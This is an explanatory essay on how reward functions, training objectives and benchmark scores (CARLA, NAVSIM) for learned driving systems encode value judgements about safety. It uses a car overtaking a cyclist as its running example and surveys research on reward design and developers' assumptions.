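# What counts as safe for a learned driving system, and who decides

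## How a driving system learns, and why "safe" has to be defined for it

A learned driving system is software that gets most of its driving behaviour from training on data or rewards, and little from hand-written rules. In the design that much recent research favours, a single neural network takes in camera images, a navigation command and the vehicle's own state, such as its speed, and outputs the path the vehicle should take over the next few seconds. Engineers use the word "policy" for the trained function that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does. A trajectory is the vehicle's path and speed over a period of time.

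In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 specialists in automated vehicles with an everyday scene. A self-driving car is on a two-way road with solid double yellow lines, which drivers may not cross. It is behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The oncoming lane is empty, no passing zone is in sight, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Suppose also that the street is so narrow that the car would pass the cyclist with less than a metre to spare if it stayed on its own side of the lines. The car can squeeze past, cross the lines and pass wide, follow close behind, or drop well back. Which choice is safe depends on how "safe" is defined, and a learned system gets its definition from the people who train it.

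### Two stages of training

Training usually begins with imitation. Engineers collect demonstrations, which are recorded human drives, and cut them into pairs: what the sensors picked up at one moment (o) and what the human driver did next (y). They then adjust the policy π until its output differs as little as possible, on average, from the human's choice over all N pairs:

minimise (1/N) × Σ mismatch(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

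That formula has no term for cyclists, the law or harm, so the policy can learn about them only from what the recorded drivers did.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why imitation alone does not make a reliable driver. Small errors accumulate, because a car that strays slightly from its lane sees a view that is rare in the recordings and has few examples of a driver recovering to learn from, so it strays further. Distance from the human's trajectory is also a crude measure of quality, since two trajectories can be equally far from it while only one brakes needlessly hard. The problem is more serious in the cyclist example. If the human driver left 1.5 metres, a loss that measures only distance penalises a plan that leaves 1.2 metres and one that leaves 1.8 equally, even though the first leaves the cyclist less room.

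So developers add a second stage, post-training, to refine the imitating policy. In one method, a stronger teacher model labels what the policy should have done in situations its own driving led to. A second method uses preferences. A rater compares two trajectories for the same situation, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so. Human raters can make these comparisons, but Yang and colleagues also describe systems that build them from rule-based safety scores, from moments when a human driver took over, or from the output of another AI model. In a third method, reinforcement learning, the policy produces many trajectories, a formula scores each one, and training makes those with high scores more likely. A fourth family of methods leaves the policy unchanged and picks the best of several candidate trajectories while the car is driving. Developers often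 add a penalty for moving far from the original imitating policy, so habits from the demonstrations can survive the second stage.

The scoring formula is the reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the standard definition. At each step the function takes the situation, the action and the situation that follows, and returns a number R. Adding these up along a trajectory gives its return G, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return J:

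G(trajectory) = Σ R(situation, action, next situation)

J(policy) = average of G over the trajectories the policy produces

Control engineers reverse the sign of the reward function, call it a cost, and minimise it. Each thing a reward function measures, such as progress, collisions or comfort, is called an attribute. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, which may be the mismatch with human driving, a preference loss, the expected return, or a benchmark score that developers use as a reward.

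The designer has to choose how heavily to penalise passing close to the cyclist, because no measurement of the road can determine the right penalty. As an invented example, suppose that passing now saves 20 seconds, that each second saved earns one point, and that the designer deducts one point for every 10 centimetres of clearance short of 1.5 metres. Passing at one metre then earns 20 points and loses 5, so the policy learns to squeeze past. If the deduction is five points per 10 centimetres, the same pass loses 25 points, and the policy learns to wait.

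### Five meanings of "safe" behind one cyclist

Safety engineering has formal definitions of safety, but they leave someone else to decide what counts as safe. ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and calls a risk unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but it does not specify those concepts. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, defines "safe" as having acceptable risk, as defined in the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means. At least five meanings are in use, and which manoeuvre counts as safe can depend on the meaning chosen.

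Safe can mean **few crashes**. The industry usually expresses this as "positive risk balance", meaning that the automated vehicle does less harm overall than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen say Waymo and Cruise put this first in their public messages, and doubt that anyone has a good baseline for the comparison. Behind the cyclist, nobody in the scene knows how likely it is that an oncoming car will appear, the cyclist will swerve, or a driver stuck behind will lose patience. Among the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed, one saw following as the way to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another argued that a car crawling behind a bicycle disrupts traffic and so creates danger. If the oncoming lane is empty and a queue is building up, minimising crashes could well mean crossing the lines and passing wide.

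The objective could instead count only at-fault collisions, meaning those that a scoring rule attributes to the automated vehicle. If the rule blames a rear-end collision on the driver behind, the car can stay behind the cyclist indefinitely without lowering its score, however many drivers run into the back of it. Following the cyclist then scores best, even where it causes more crashes in total. Koopman and Widen reject this meaning of safety in their own proposed definitions because blame does not change whether a loss occurred.

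**Compliance with traffic law.** In the scene as the specialists saw it, the law requires the car to stay behind the cyclist. In Britain, that depends on the cyclist's speed. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* forbids overtaking across a solid white centre line, but *Lines and lane markings on the road* allows a driver to cross it on a clear road if necessary to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. The Code also advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and to stay behind if they cannot. That clearance is guidance, whereas the ban on crossing the line is backed by statute. If a programmer encodes only the ban and also rewards progress, the objective will favour squeezing past the cyclist inside the lane.

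Only one of the 18 specialists, who works on the law of automated vehicles, thought the car should follow the cyclist. Several others wanted it to cross the lines. Because the researchers interviewed so few people and chose them for their expertise, the interviews are better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each one is. Koopman and Widen give a contrasting example, a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a safety recall. They argue that even if a study found that rolling stops reduce rear-end collisions, people would still be likely to see unreasonable risk in a machine that breaks the law by design.

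**Risk fairly spread among road users.** Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Some stakeholders would object to it despite the lower total. On the narrow street, squeezing past the cyclist puts nearly all the risk of injury on the cyclist, while the passenger gets all the time saved. Passing wide moves some of the risk to the passenger and to anyone who might come the other way. Someone who cares about how risk is spread could prefer to wait even where passing is slightly better overall, because the cyclist gains nothing from being overtaken.

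**Other people feeling safe.** British Cycling, which campaigns on close passing, calls a close pass terrifying for the rider in *Highway Code: Close passing* (2022) and says that such passes lead many people to give up cycling. Yet a pass at 80 centimetres that touches nobody adds nothing to a crash count. Three of Suryana and colleagues' specialists also raised the stress a cyclist feels when a car stays close behind and will not overtake. Defining safety as other people feeling safe therefore favours dropping well back or passing very wide. An at-fault count treats dropping back and tailgating the same, as long as the car never hits the bicycle. Some people may feel safer with automation, such as a cyclist whose public comment appears in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). Drivers had hit this cyclist several times, and the cyclist felt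 much safer riding near driverless cars than near human drivers.

### The value specification problem

Someone has to choose among these meanings, or combine them, before training can start. Value specification means deciding which outcomes matter, to whom and how much, and writing those decisions into the training objective.

Part of the difficulty is sheer number. Knox and colleagues list among the attributes of driving the progress made towards the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passenger's experience, and then the effects outside the vehicle: on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the government that maintains the road, air pollution and the climate. A designer has to put a number on each and combine them all into one figure. Their list of stakeholders, the people and bodies whose interests the figure should respect,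 is just as long:

- passengers and other users, and end consumers
- partner businesses such as taxi and ride-sharing companies
- vehicle manufacturers
- government regulators
- funders of research
- pedestrians, cyclists, residents and the passengers of other vehicles nearby
- society more broadly

The right weight for each may vary by vehicle and region, since driving cultures differ. Knox and colleagues conclude that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes local context as an input.

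Leaving an outcome out of a reward function is still a decision about it, because the policy is then neither rewarded nor penalised for it. Knox and colleagues include this point among eight checks for flawed rewards. A reward based only on progress and collisions, for example, gives the same collision score to a pass at 80 centimetres and a pass at two metres, so if the wider pass takes slightly longer, the narrow one scores higher overall. The policy will then learn to pass closely, even if the designer never thought about clearance. According to Yang and colleagues, developers usually tune the weights in such rewards by hand, and a policy can raise its composite score by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall.

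One would like to measure how well a given reward function fits the interests of the people it affects. In 2021 Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to do that. Designers, as far as they could tell from anecdote, trained a policy, watched it drive and judged by eye. Since then *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which trajectory of each pair is better, the reward function ranks the same pairs by expected return, and the coefficient gives the agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) states the formula, which is a standard statistic for comparing rankings:

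(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, Q the number they rank in opposite ways, X the number that only the reward ranks as ties, and Y the number that only the person ranks as ties. Suppose a cyclist ranks ten pairs. Six differ in whether there is a collision, and the reward ranks all six as she does. The other four differ only in clearance, which the reward does not measure, so it ranks them as ties. The coefficient is 6/√(10 × 6), or about 0.77. That is fairly high for a reward that ignores something she worries about every day, and it would be higher with fewer clearance pairs. The result depends on who does the ranking and which pairs they see. It also measures fit to only one stakeholder's preferences, so one reward could score high against a manufacturer's rankings and another against a cyclist's, and the coefficient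 would not settle which reward to use. The coefficient is useful, but no accepted method yet measures fit to the interests of everyone on the list.

### How to encode values, and whose

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates two questions in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on human values. The technical question is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values to encode and who has the right to decide. Getting a car to keep 1.5 metres from a bicycle in rain and poor light is a technical problem. Whether the distance should be 1.5 metres, and whether a passenger's lateness can ever justify less, are normative questions that better engineering will not answer.

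Gabriel doubts that the technical part can be solved first and the values added later, because the training method affects which values it can express. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral views that add up good and bad consequences. It fits less well with rights, which forbid doing certain things to a person whatever the total. In a weighted sum, enough saved seconds will always outweigh the harm of a closer pass. A rule against passing within 1.5 metres doesn't allow that trade-off, but Gabriel notes that the techniques for training under such constraints need someone to specify the constraints fully in advance, and tend to respect them only approximately.

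Gabriel argues that learning a system's values from how people drive still leaves a normative question, because someone must decide whose driving to learn from, which data to use and whom to leave out. What people do is also a poor guide to what they ought to do, since they may be mistaken. For example, *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports measurements from a bicycle of how closely drivers passed it. The average gap was 169 centimetres, a third of the passes were closer than five feet (152 centimetres), and the closest was 88 centimetres. A policy that imitated those drivers perfectly would have no training error, but by the five-foot guideline it would pass too close about one time in three.

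Much of the alignment literature is less helpful on whose idea of safety should count. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical discussion assumes one person and one machine, and that alignment with a whole society also needs serious thought. A car in traffic affects many people who, unlike its passenger, did not choose to be involved. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, add that an influential definition of an AI accident measures harm against the designer's intentions. By that definition, a car that squeezes past the cyclist exactly as its designers intended has had no accident and shows no fault. They want safety requirements to come from broad deliberation among the people affected, with real room for dissent, instead of from a small group of developers and entrepreneurs.

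Anyone who writes or audits a training objective can start by looking at who designed it and what they brought to it. The next steps are to identify the value judgements in the reward or benchmark score, test them against judgements nearly everyone shares, check what the system has learned from human drivers and raters, and look for people whose risk is hidden by an average. The last steps are to gather the views of those affected, combine the ones that conflict, write the result into the system, and hold the objective to a public standard.

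## How designers' experience and assumptions enter the objective

Developers usually define safe driving piecemeal, as they choose what to measure, which streets to record, or which number to change after a disappointing training run. Mathematics does not settle these choices, so developers draw on what they know, including their own driving experience.

### From the list of attributes to the business plan

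When Knox and colleagues tried writing a few attributes themselves, they soon relied on personal experience. For progress, they considered the obvious measure, the share of the route covered. That gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others. They thought this was wrong because they would prefer the second car for their own commutes. Most commuters would probably agree, but someone fleeing a wildfire might prefer the first.

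They also thought of the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes late. Designers may think less readily of what people outside the car experience. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, by ethnographers who worked with engineers at Nissan, notes that when the engineers implement how the car moves, they do not start by considering what the movement communicates to other road users. If a car creeps forward while it waits for someone to cross, a reward function that measures progress counts the few centimetres as a gain, but the person on the kerb may think the car is not going to stop.

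In 13 of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, the reward function included reward shaping, which rewards habits that usually go with good driving so that the policy learns faster. The habits included staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, not changing lanes and keeping out of the oncoming lane. These are sensible habits, but some situations require a driver to break them. For example, penalties for leaving the centre of the lane and for entering the oncoming lane both discourage a car from giving a cyclist more room. One team acknowledged that the car it had trained for a racing game missed the best line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

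Developers also choose which scenes the policy learns from. *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on more than 50 interviews, including 16 with people in research and development at self-driving technology companies. One developer said that even a small operating area contains an "almost infinite" number of scenarios to test, so somebody has to choose among them. The industry calls situations that the system cannot account for "edge cases", but they can be ordinary for the people in them. Another interviewee said that the driver's handbook doesn't mention people who cross the street on a skateboard.

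The choice of scenes can matter a great deal. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and according to Raji and Dobbe the software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Whatever caused that failure, a developer who collects pedestrian scenes mainly at marked crossings risks repeating it.

Every collection of scenes also reflects the place it came from. Tennant and Stilgoe point out that members of the public label street images for self-driving systems when they complete Google's Recaptcha tests, and that the streets are normally American. One of their interviewees explained that "the software learns on white lines" and can come to depend on them, which is a problem on a country lane that has none. The choice of human driver matters as much as the choice of street. Someone who learned to drive where people merge by edging into the queue may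 find a car that waits for a clear gap obstructive, while someone from a quiet suburb may find the edging car dangerous. If either of them chose the demonstrations, that person's idea of a normal merge would become the policy's training target.

If training uses ratings, the instructions to raters add further assumptions. For example, raters told to prefer the smoother drive can favour a car that slows gently near a child on a scooter over one that brakes hard and stops farther from the child.

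Tennant and Stilgoe describe cost and reward functions that balance safety with efficiency, and how much delay a company can tolerate depends partly on what it sells. An interviewee who worked on low-speed shuttles said that theirs handled an edge case by stopping and waiting. Others felt that a car has to keep making progress. A taxi service whose revenue depends on trips per hour has a reason to put more weight on journey time at a busy junction, and a service that sells a comfortable ride has a reason to penalise hard braking. The braking penalty also applies when the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who may or may not step out.

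Investors can influence where a self-driving car has to work. The head of one start-up had limited its vehicles to freeways because freeways are easier to control, and told Tennant and Stilgoe that investors took this as an admission that the engineering team wasn't good. In separate work on the governance of self-driving cars, Stilgoe argues that assumptions about social needs, solvable problems and economic opportunities shape the technology. The decision to stay on freeways involved all three kinds of assumption.

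### Tuning until the driving looks right

After designers list the attributes, they have to give each one a weight. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind published driving systems how they had set the weights. All eight teams that described their process had used some version of trial and error. They wrote a reward function as a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or the attributes, and repeated this until the driving satisfied them.

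A designer might do this with the cyclist on the narrow street. In the first version, the car stays behind the bicycle for a minute, which looks timid, so the designer halves the penalty for passing close. The car now overtakes with a metre to spare. If the designer passes cyclists at about that distance, this looks normal and the tuning stops, although no one has decided that one metre is safe. A designer who cycles to work might have stopped at an earlier version, or gone back and raised the penalty.

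Knox and colleagues' objections to the method are mostly technical. The reward function is supposed to define the problem, so a designer who changes it because the policy performs poorly is changing the problem to suit the solution. The tuned weights may also work only with the learning algorithm, training length and other conditions used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train longer with the final reward function than with the trial versions. If so, the designers choose the weights by watching policies at an earlier stage of learning than the one they eventually use.

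They do accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, because shaping rewards help the system learn but don't define success. A designer may also change the true reward after seeing something that changes their understanding of which outcomes matter. For example, if the simulated car drives through a puddle and soaks the cyclist, the designer can legitimately add an attribute for spray, but they shouldn't cut the clearance penalty just because training has stalled.

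An auditor who sees only the final weights cannot tell these two changes apart. A log of every version, with what the designer saw and why they changed the number, would let the auditor distinguish them. Published papers rarely provide anything close to this much detail. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one thoroughly described even the final reward function and the basic settings of the problem, such as what ends a drive. For the other nine, the researchers had to write to the teams.

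### Thirty practitioners, one simple task

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. In a controlled study, they also watched 30 people from four American research universities design a reward function: 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. Each participant had an hour, thought aloud, and received $40, plus $10 for a result in the top ten.

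In the task, which was unrelated to driving, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

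The designers could have rewarded the goal directly, with one point for every step on which the creature is fed and zero otherwise. Every algorithm available to them could learn from that reward. But 97% of the designers added shaping, and they tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each.

Booth and colleagues then checked whether the best possible policy under each submitted reward function was also the best policy for the goal. This was true for 25 of the 30 reward functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. So 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward function that did not reliably match the goal, even though they had only four numbers to set and, unlike in driving, no other road users to account for.

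Some of the submissions printed in the analysis give an idea of how much the participants differed from one another, although the analysis compares each reward function with the goal rather than with the other participants' functions.

| State of the creature | The goal itself | Participant 20 | Participant 23 | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −5 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
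| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

All three reward the creature for being hungry but not thirsty, a state with no value under the goal. Participant 25's reward function also penalises a state that the goal counts as full success. The best policy under it is to stand by the water and drink forever.

The main cause was that most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was on its own. Only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time, although the algorithm maximises the total. The same mistake is easy to make in driving. Suppose a designer gives 0.1 points for every second the car keeps a proper gap behind a cyclist, and 5 points for a safe overtake. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but a minute of following earns 6 points, so the policy scores highest by staying behind the cyclist for as long as the road allows.

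Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward function so closely to one algorithm that it does worse with others. They examined the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final one worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a version that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. I would rely less on this figure than on the 53%, if only because the discarded version had to win by just 2% of the highest possible score, and with only one of the three algorithms. Some of the losses were very large, though. With one standard algorithm, a version that participant 20 had discarded kept the creature fed for 138,092 steps during training, compared with 1,031 for the submitted version.

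A larger computer experiment supports the same point. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the creature did with each, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using the statistic behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The results ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so knowing which weights produced good behaviour under one setting was almost no help in predicting which would do so under another. If driving systems behave similarly, a team that changes its learning algorithm but keeps its old weights should check the driving again.

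The researchers gave everyone in the experiment the same written goal. The study therefore shows that skilled people can fail to put an agreed goal into numbers. It did not test whether people with different life experiences would choose different goals, which is the harder problem on a real street.

### What developers say about safety

Evidence about developers' own views comes mostly from interviews. *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI* (Larsson and Jönelid, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, compared designers, defined as people who work on user experience or study information systems, with engineers, who work on the technical side. Larsson and Jönelid interviewed three people from each group online, for 28 minutes on average. Most of the interviewees were academics, and the students assigned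 them to a group based on what each said about their work.

The groups differed most on transparency. The engineers cared about whether developers could inspect the system, and one said the end user "does not need to know how it works". The designers thought users would not trust a car that didn't explain itself. On reliability, the engineers were ready to trust a car once it had passed the relevant tests, but the designers wanted to see it in wide use first. One designer thought this should take about a year.

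The two groups differed least on safety. Both rated it as highly important and wanted to cause as little harm as possible to people, animals and the environment. But people who all put safety first could still disagree about how much room to leave a cyclist, and the thesis did not ask them to set a clearance or choose between two manoeuvres. Suryana and colleagues did ask their specialists to choose, and the specialists disagreed. Only one voted for staying behind the cyclist. That specialist's legal background may explain the vote, but one person is too few to tell.

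Larsson and Jönelid had also expected people with long careers in industry to take a narrower view of ethics than recent graduates, but their interviews did not confirm this. With such a small sample, the result is only weak evidence against the idea, though plausible assumptions about how someone's background shapes their views may still be wrong.

*My Precious Crash Data* (2025) gives some detail on who does the job. It reports interviews with insiders from different companies, whom the researchers recruited through their professional networks. They included a computer vision engineer with about 15 years' experience and a manager of data annotation with about five. These two see very different parts of the system and could well have different ideas of what goes wrong on the road. But the interviews were about the data companies need and why they don't share it, so they cannot show whether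 the two would write different reward functions.

Safety drivers, experienced drivers whom companies hire to supervise test vehicles in real traffic, know the car's behaviour at first hand. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), based on interviews with 26 of them, describes how they cope with defective algorithms and have to take on risks that build up earlier in the development process. A safety driver may know that the car brakes late for bicycles long before that appears in any statistic, but this knowledge changes the objective only if someone passes it on to the people who set the weights.

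### How much the designer decides

To say that designers' experience determines what counts as safe would be a much stronger claim. It would be true only if a designer's background shaped their idea of safe driving, that idea shaped the reward function, the reward function shaped the driving, and nobody could correct the result afterwards.

The best-supported claim is that the reward function affects behaviour. Booth and colleagues showed this experimentally, though only on a grid, and the racing car that kept to the middle of the track is an example from simulated driving. The eight teams' accounts show that designers tune the weights until they are satisfied, but not what satisfied them or whether a different person would have stopped elsewhere. The claim that designers' backgrounds shape their ideas of safe driving rests on a few interviews and on inference. I find it plausible, but none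 of the evidence above tests it.

Other people can and do overrule designers. The driving system that rolled through stop signs was recalled, even though somebody presumably thought its behaviour was right. Larsson and Jönelid's interviewees said that they usually settle ethical disagreements in a project by turning to EU legislation and what the customer wants. The law does not settle every choice, however. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think* points out that a developer can build a vehicle always to drive as safely as possible or always to obey the law, but cannot always do both. Under UL 4600, the company writes the safety case itself, but this still gives other people an argument they can challenge.

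Crash data can reveal mistakes in a designer's visual judgement that watching more simulations would not. But some of the figures companies report also depend on human judgement. California requires them to report disengagements, which include the moments when a safety driver takes over. As Knox and colleagues explain, a takeover often prevents a collision, so a cautious safety driver can make the same software look worse on miles per disengagement and better on miles per collision than a bolder driver would.

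Company review depends on the people who carry it out. Raji and Dobbe report that in the Uber case, managers could check afterwards how the vehicle operators had behaved, but rarely did. American crash investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

These checks work best on things that rules cover or crash reports record. In the cyclist scene, the law can settle whether the car may cross the line, and enough crash data might show whether waiting behind the bicycle causes collisions. Neither will settle how many seconds of a passenger's time are worth a frightening pass that hurts nobody, and for now whoever is tuning the weights will probably decide that.

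## Reading the value judgements in a reward or benchmark score

When a designer sets reward weights by trial and error, outsiders rarely learn the reasons for the numbers. But once a formula is public, anyone can use it to score two imaginary drives and see which scores higher. A driving benchmark is a fixed set of scenes or routes with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks are a good place to practise because their organisers publish the formulas.

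These formulas now also affect what cars learn. Yang and colleagues list benchmark scores among the common rewards in post-training. In *FocusDrive* (2026), for example, the reward for each trajectory is its score on the NAVSIM benchmark, and training compares trajectories within each scene. The policy therefore learns to favour trajectories that score well under weights the organisers chose for ranking planners.

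A score can influence driving in other ways too. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, trained a network to predict each component of the NAVSIM score for every candidate trajectory, and the car takes the candidate with the best weighted total. Changing the weights changes how the car drives, with no retraining. They suggest that one user may prefer safety and comfort while another wants faster progress, but a cyclist beside the car has no say in the weights. Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLA-M0*, use the NAVSIM score to pick out the failures their system should remember and learn from, so a frightening pass that scores well would never enter that memory.

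### Four questions to ask of a score

An auditor can get a long way with these questions:

1. What counts? List every attribute, then ask what a cyclist or a resident would want to add.
2. What multiplies, and what merely adds? If a collision multiplies the score by zero, no amount of progress can make up for it within that drive. If it only takes away points, enough progress can.
3. What trades against what? Look for two very different drives with the same score, because a policy trained on that score has no reason to prefer either. An indifference point, the crash risk at which a reward function values driving and staying parked equally, is one such match.
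4. What do the rules excuse? Find the violations that carry no penalty, and the designers' reasons for letting them go.

The questions work best for scores defined by a written formula. A score based on people's ratings, such as Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, also requires an audit of the raters.

### The CARLA Leaderboard

CARLA is a driving simulator, and its Leaderboard ranks systems by how well they drive set routes. In every version, the score for one route is

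driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route the car completes. P is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes.

In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each type of infraction has a factor p, which multiplies P every time the infraction happens. With n for the number of infractions of each type, this gives

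P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the latest version, each type has a coefficient c instead, and the coefficients add up in the denominator:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

| Infraction | p in version 1.0 | c in version 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
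| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | none | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Taking over four minutes to get past a blocked scene | none | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving slower than nearby traffic, for each quarter of the route | none | up to 0.40 | 0.71 or higher |

A car that finishes the route after hitting one pedestrian scores 100 × 0.50 = 50 in both versions. A car that hits nobody but stops halfway also scores 50. Most people would think the second car did much better, but training a policy on this score would not favour the second car's behaviour over the first's. The simulator ends a run if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route or does nothing for 180 seconds, but a collision does not end it.

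The coefficients also determine how much each violation counts relative to the others. In version 2.1, hitting one pedestrian lowers the score exactly as much as running four stop signs. In version 1.0, running two red lights (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) lowers the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian, but in version 2.1 it takes three red lights to exceed the pedestrian penalty. CARLA's only explanation for the coefficients is that they reflect severity.

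The two formulas differ more when a car keeps making mistakes. A second pedestrian lowers P to 0.25 in version 1.0, but only to 0.33 in version 2.1. Imagine a car that hits one pedestrian at the end of each quarter of a route. Its score depends on how far it gets:

| Where the car stops | Score in version 1.0 | Score in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After a quarter, one pedestrian hit | 12.5 | 12.5 |
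| Halfway, two hit | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| After three quarters, three hit | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| At the end, four hit | 6.3 | 20.0 |

Under version 1.0, this car scores lower if it carries on after the second collision, but under version 2.1 it gains points with every further quarter, even though it hits someone each time. CARLA doesn't give a reason for the change. One possibility is that the old formula let a developer raise a bad system's score by making it stop early, which hides how it would have driven on the rest of the route. That would be a sensible concern when ranking systems, but if the new formula is used as a reward, it reduces the penalty for hitting each additional pedestrian.

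CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* introduced penalties for driving more slowly than nearby traffic. In version 2.1, a car that incurs the maximum slow-driving penalty in all four quarters and hits nobody scores 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 38. That is about 12 points lower than the score of a car that keeps up with traffic and hits a pedestrian. A cautious car is unlikely to incur the maximum penalty every time, but an auditor should know that the formula allows this result.

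Neither version has an entry for passing distance, so a car can pass 10 centimetres from a cyclist without a penalty. The list also doesn't mention cyclists separately. An auditor would have to find out whether hitting a cyclist is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian or only as heavily as hitting a vehicle.

### NAVSIM and the PDM Score

NAVSIM uses recordings of real driving. The policy receives the sensor data from one moment and commits to a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that trajectory while everyone else on the road repeats what they did in the recording. The benchmark's founding paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), rates the result with the PDM Score, or PDMS, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a planner built from hand-written rules:

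PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the five parts:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on lanes, intersections and parking areas, and 0 if any corner of it leaves them.
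- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car is always more than 0.9 seconds from hitting something, supposing it held its speed and heading, and 0 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is how far the car gets along its route, as a share of what the rule-based planner estimates it could safely cover. It runs from 0 to 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits derived from human driving, and 0 otherwise.

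The terms for collisions and leaving the road multiply the rest of the score, so either can reduce it to zero, because the designers consider avoiding both imperative for road users' safety. The other three terms are added together, so the car can lose one and keep the rest. A car that makes full progress but comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 7/12. A car that makes no progress, in perfect safety and comfort, scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, which is also 7/12. The formula therefore penalises a near miss and four wasted seconds equally. The designers discard low progress scores when the planner itself could safely cover less than five metres, so a car with nowhere to go isn't penalised for staying put.

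The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from the rule-based planner and a 2023 competition. The designers call them reasonable and robust, because the top three entries in their own 2024 competition would have kept their places with equal weights. This is good evidence that the weights hardly affected who won, but much weaker evidence about how they affect a policy trained on the score. Entries that keep their rank when scored with equal weights could still have learned to drive differently if trained with them.

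### How adding a term makes a near miss cheaper

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, present NAVSIM's second version, which uses the Extended PDM Score, or EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC is driving direction compliance, which penalises travel in an oncoming lane. TLC is traffic light compliance, and LK is lane keeping. HC and EC replace the old comfort term. HC also accounts for the car's recent motion, and EC checks that successive plans agree.

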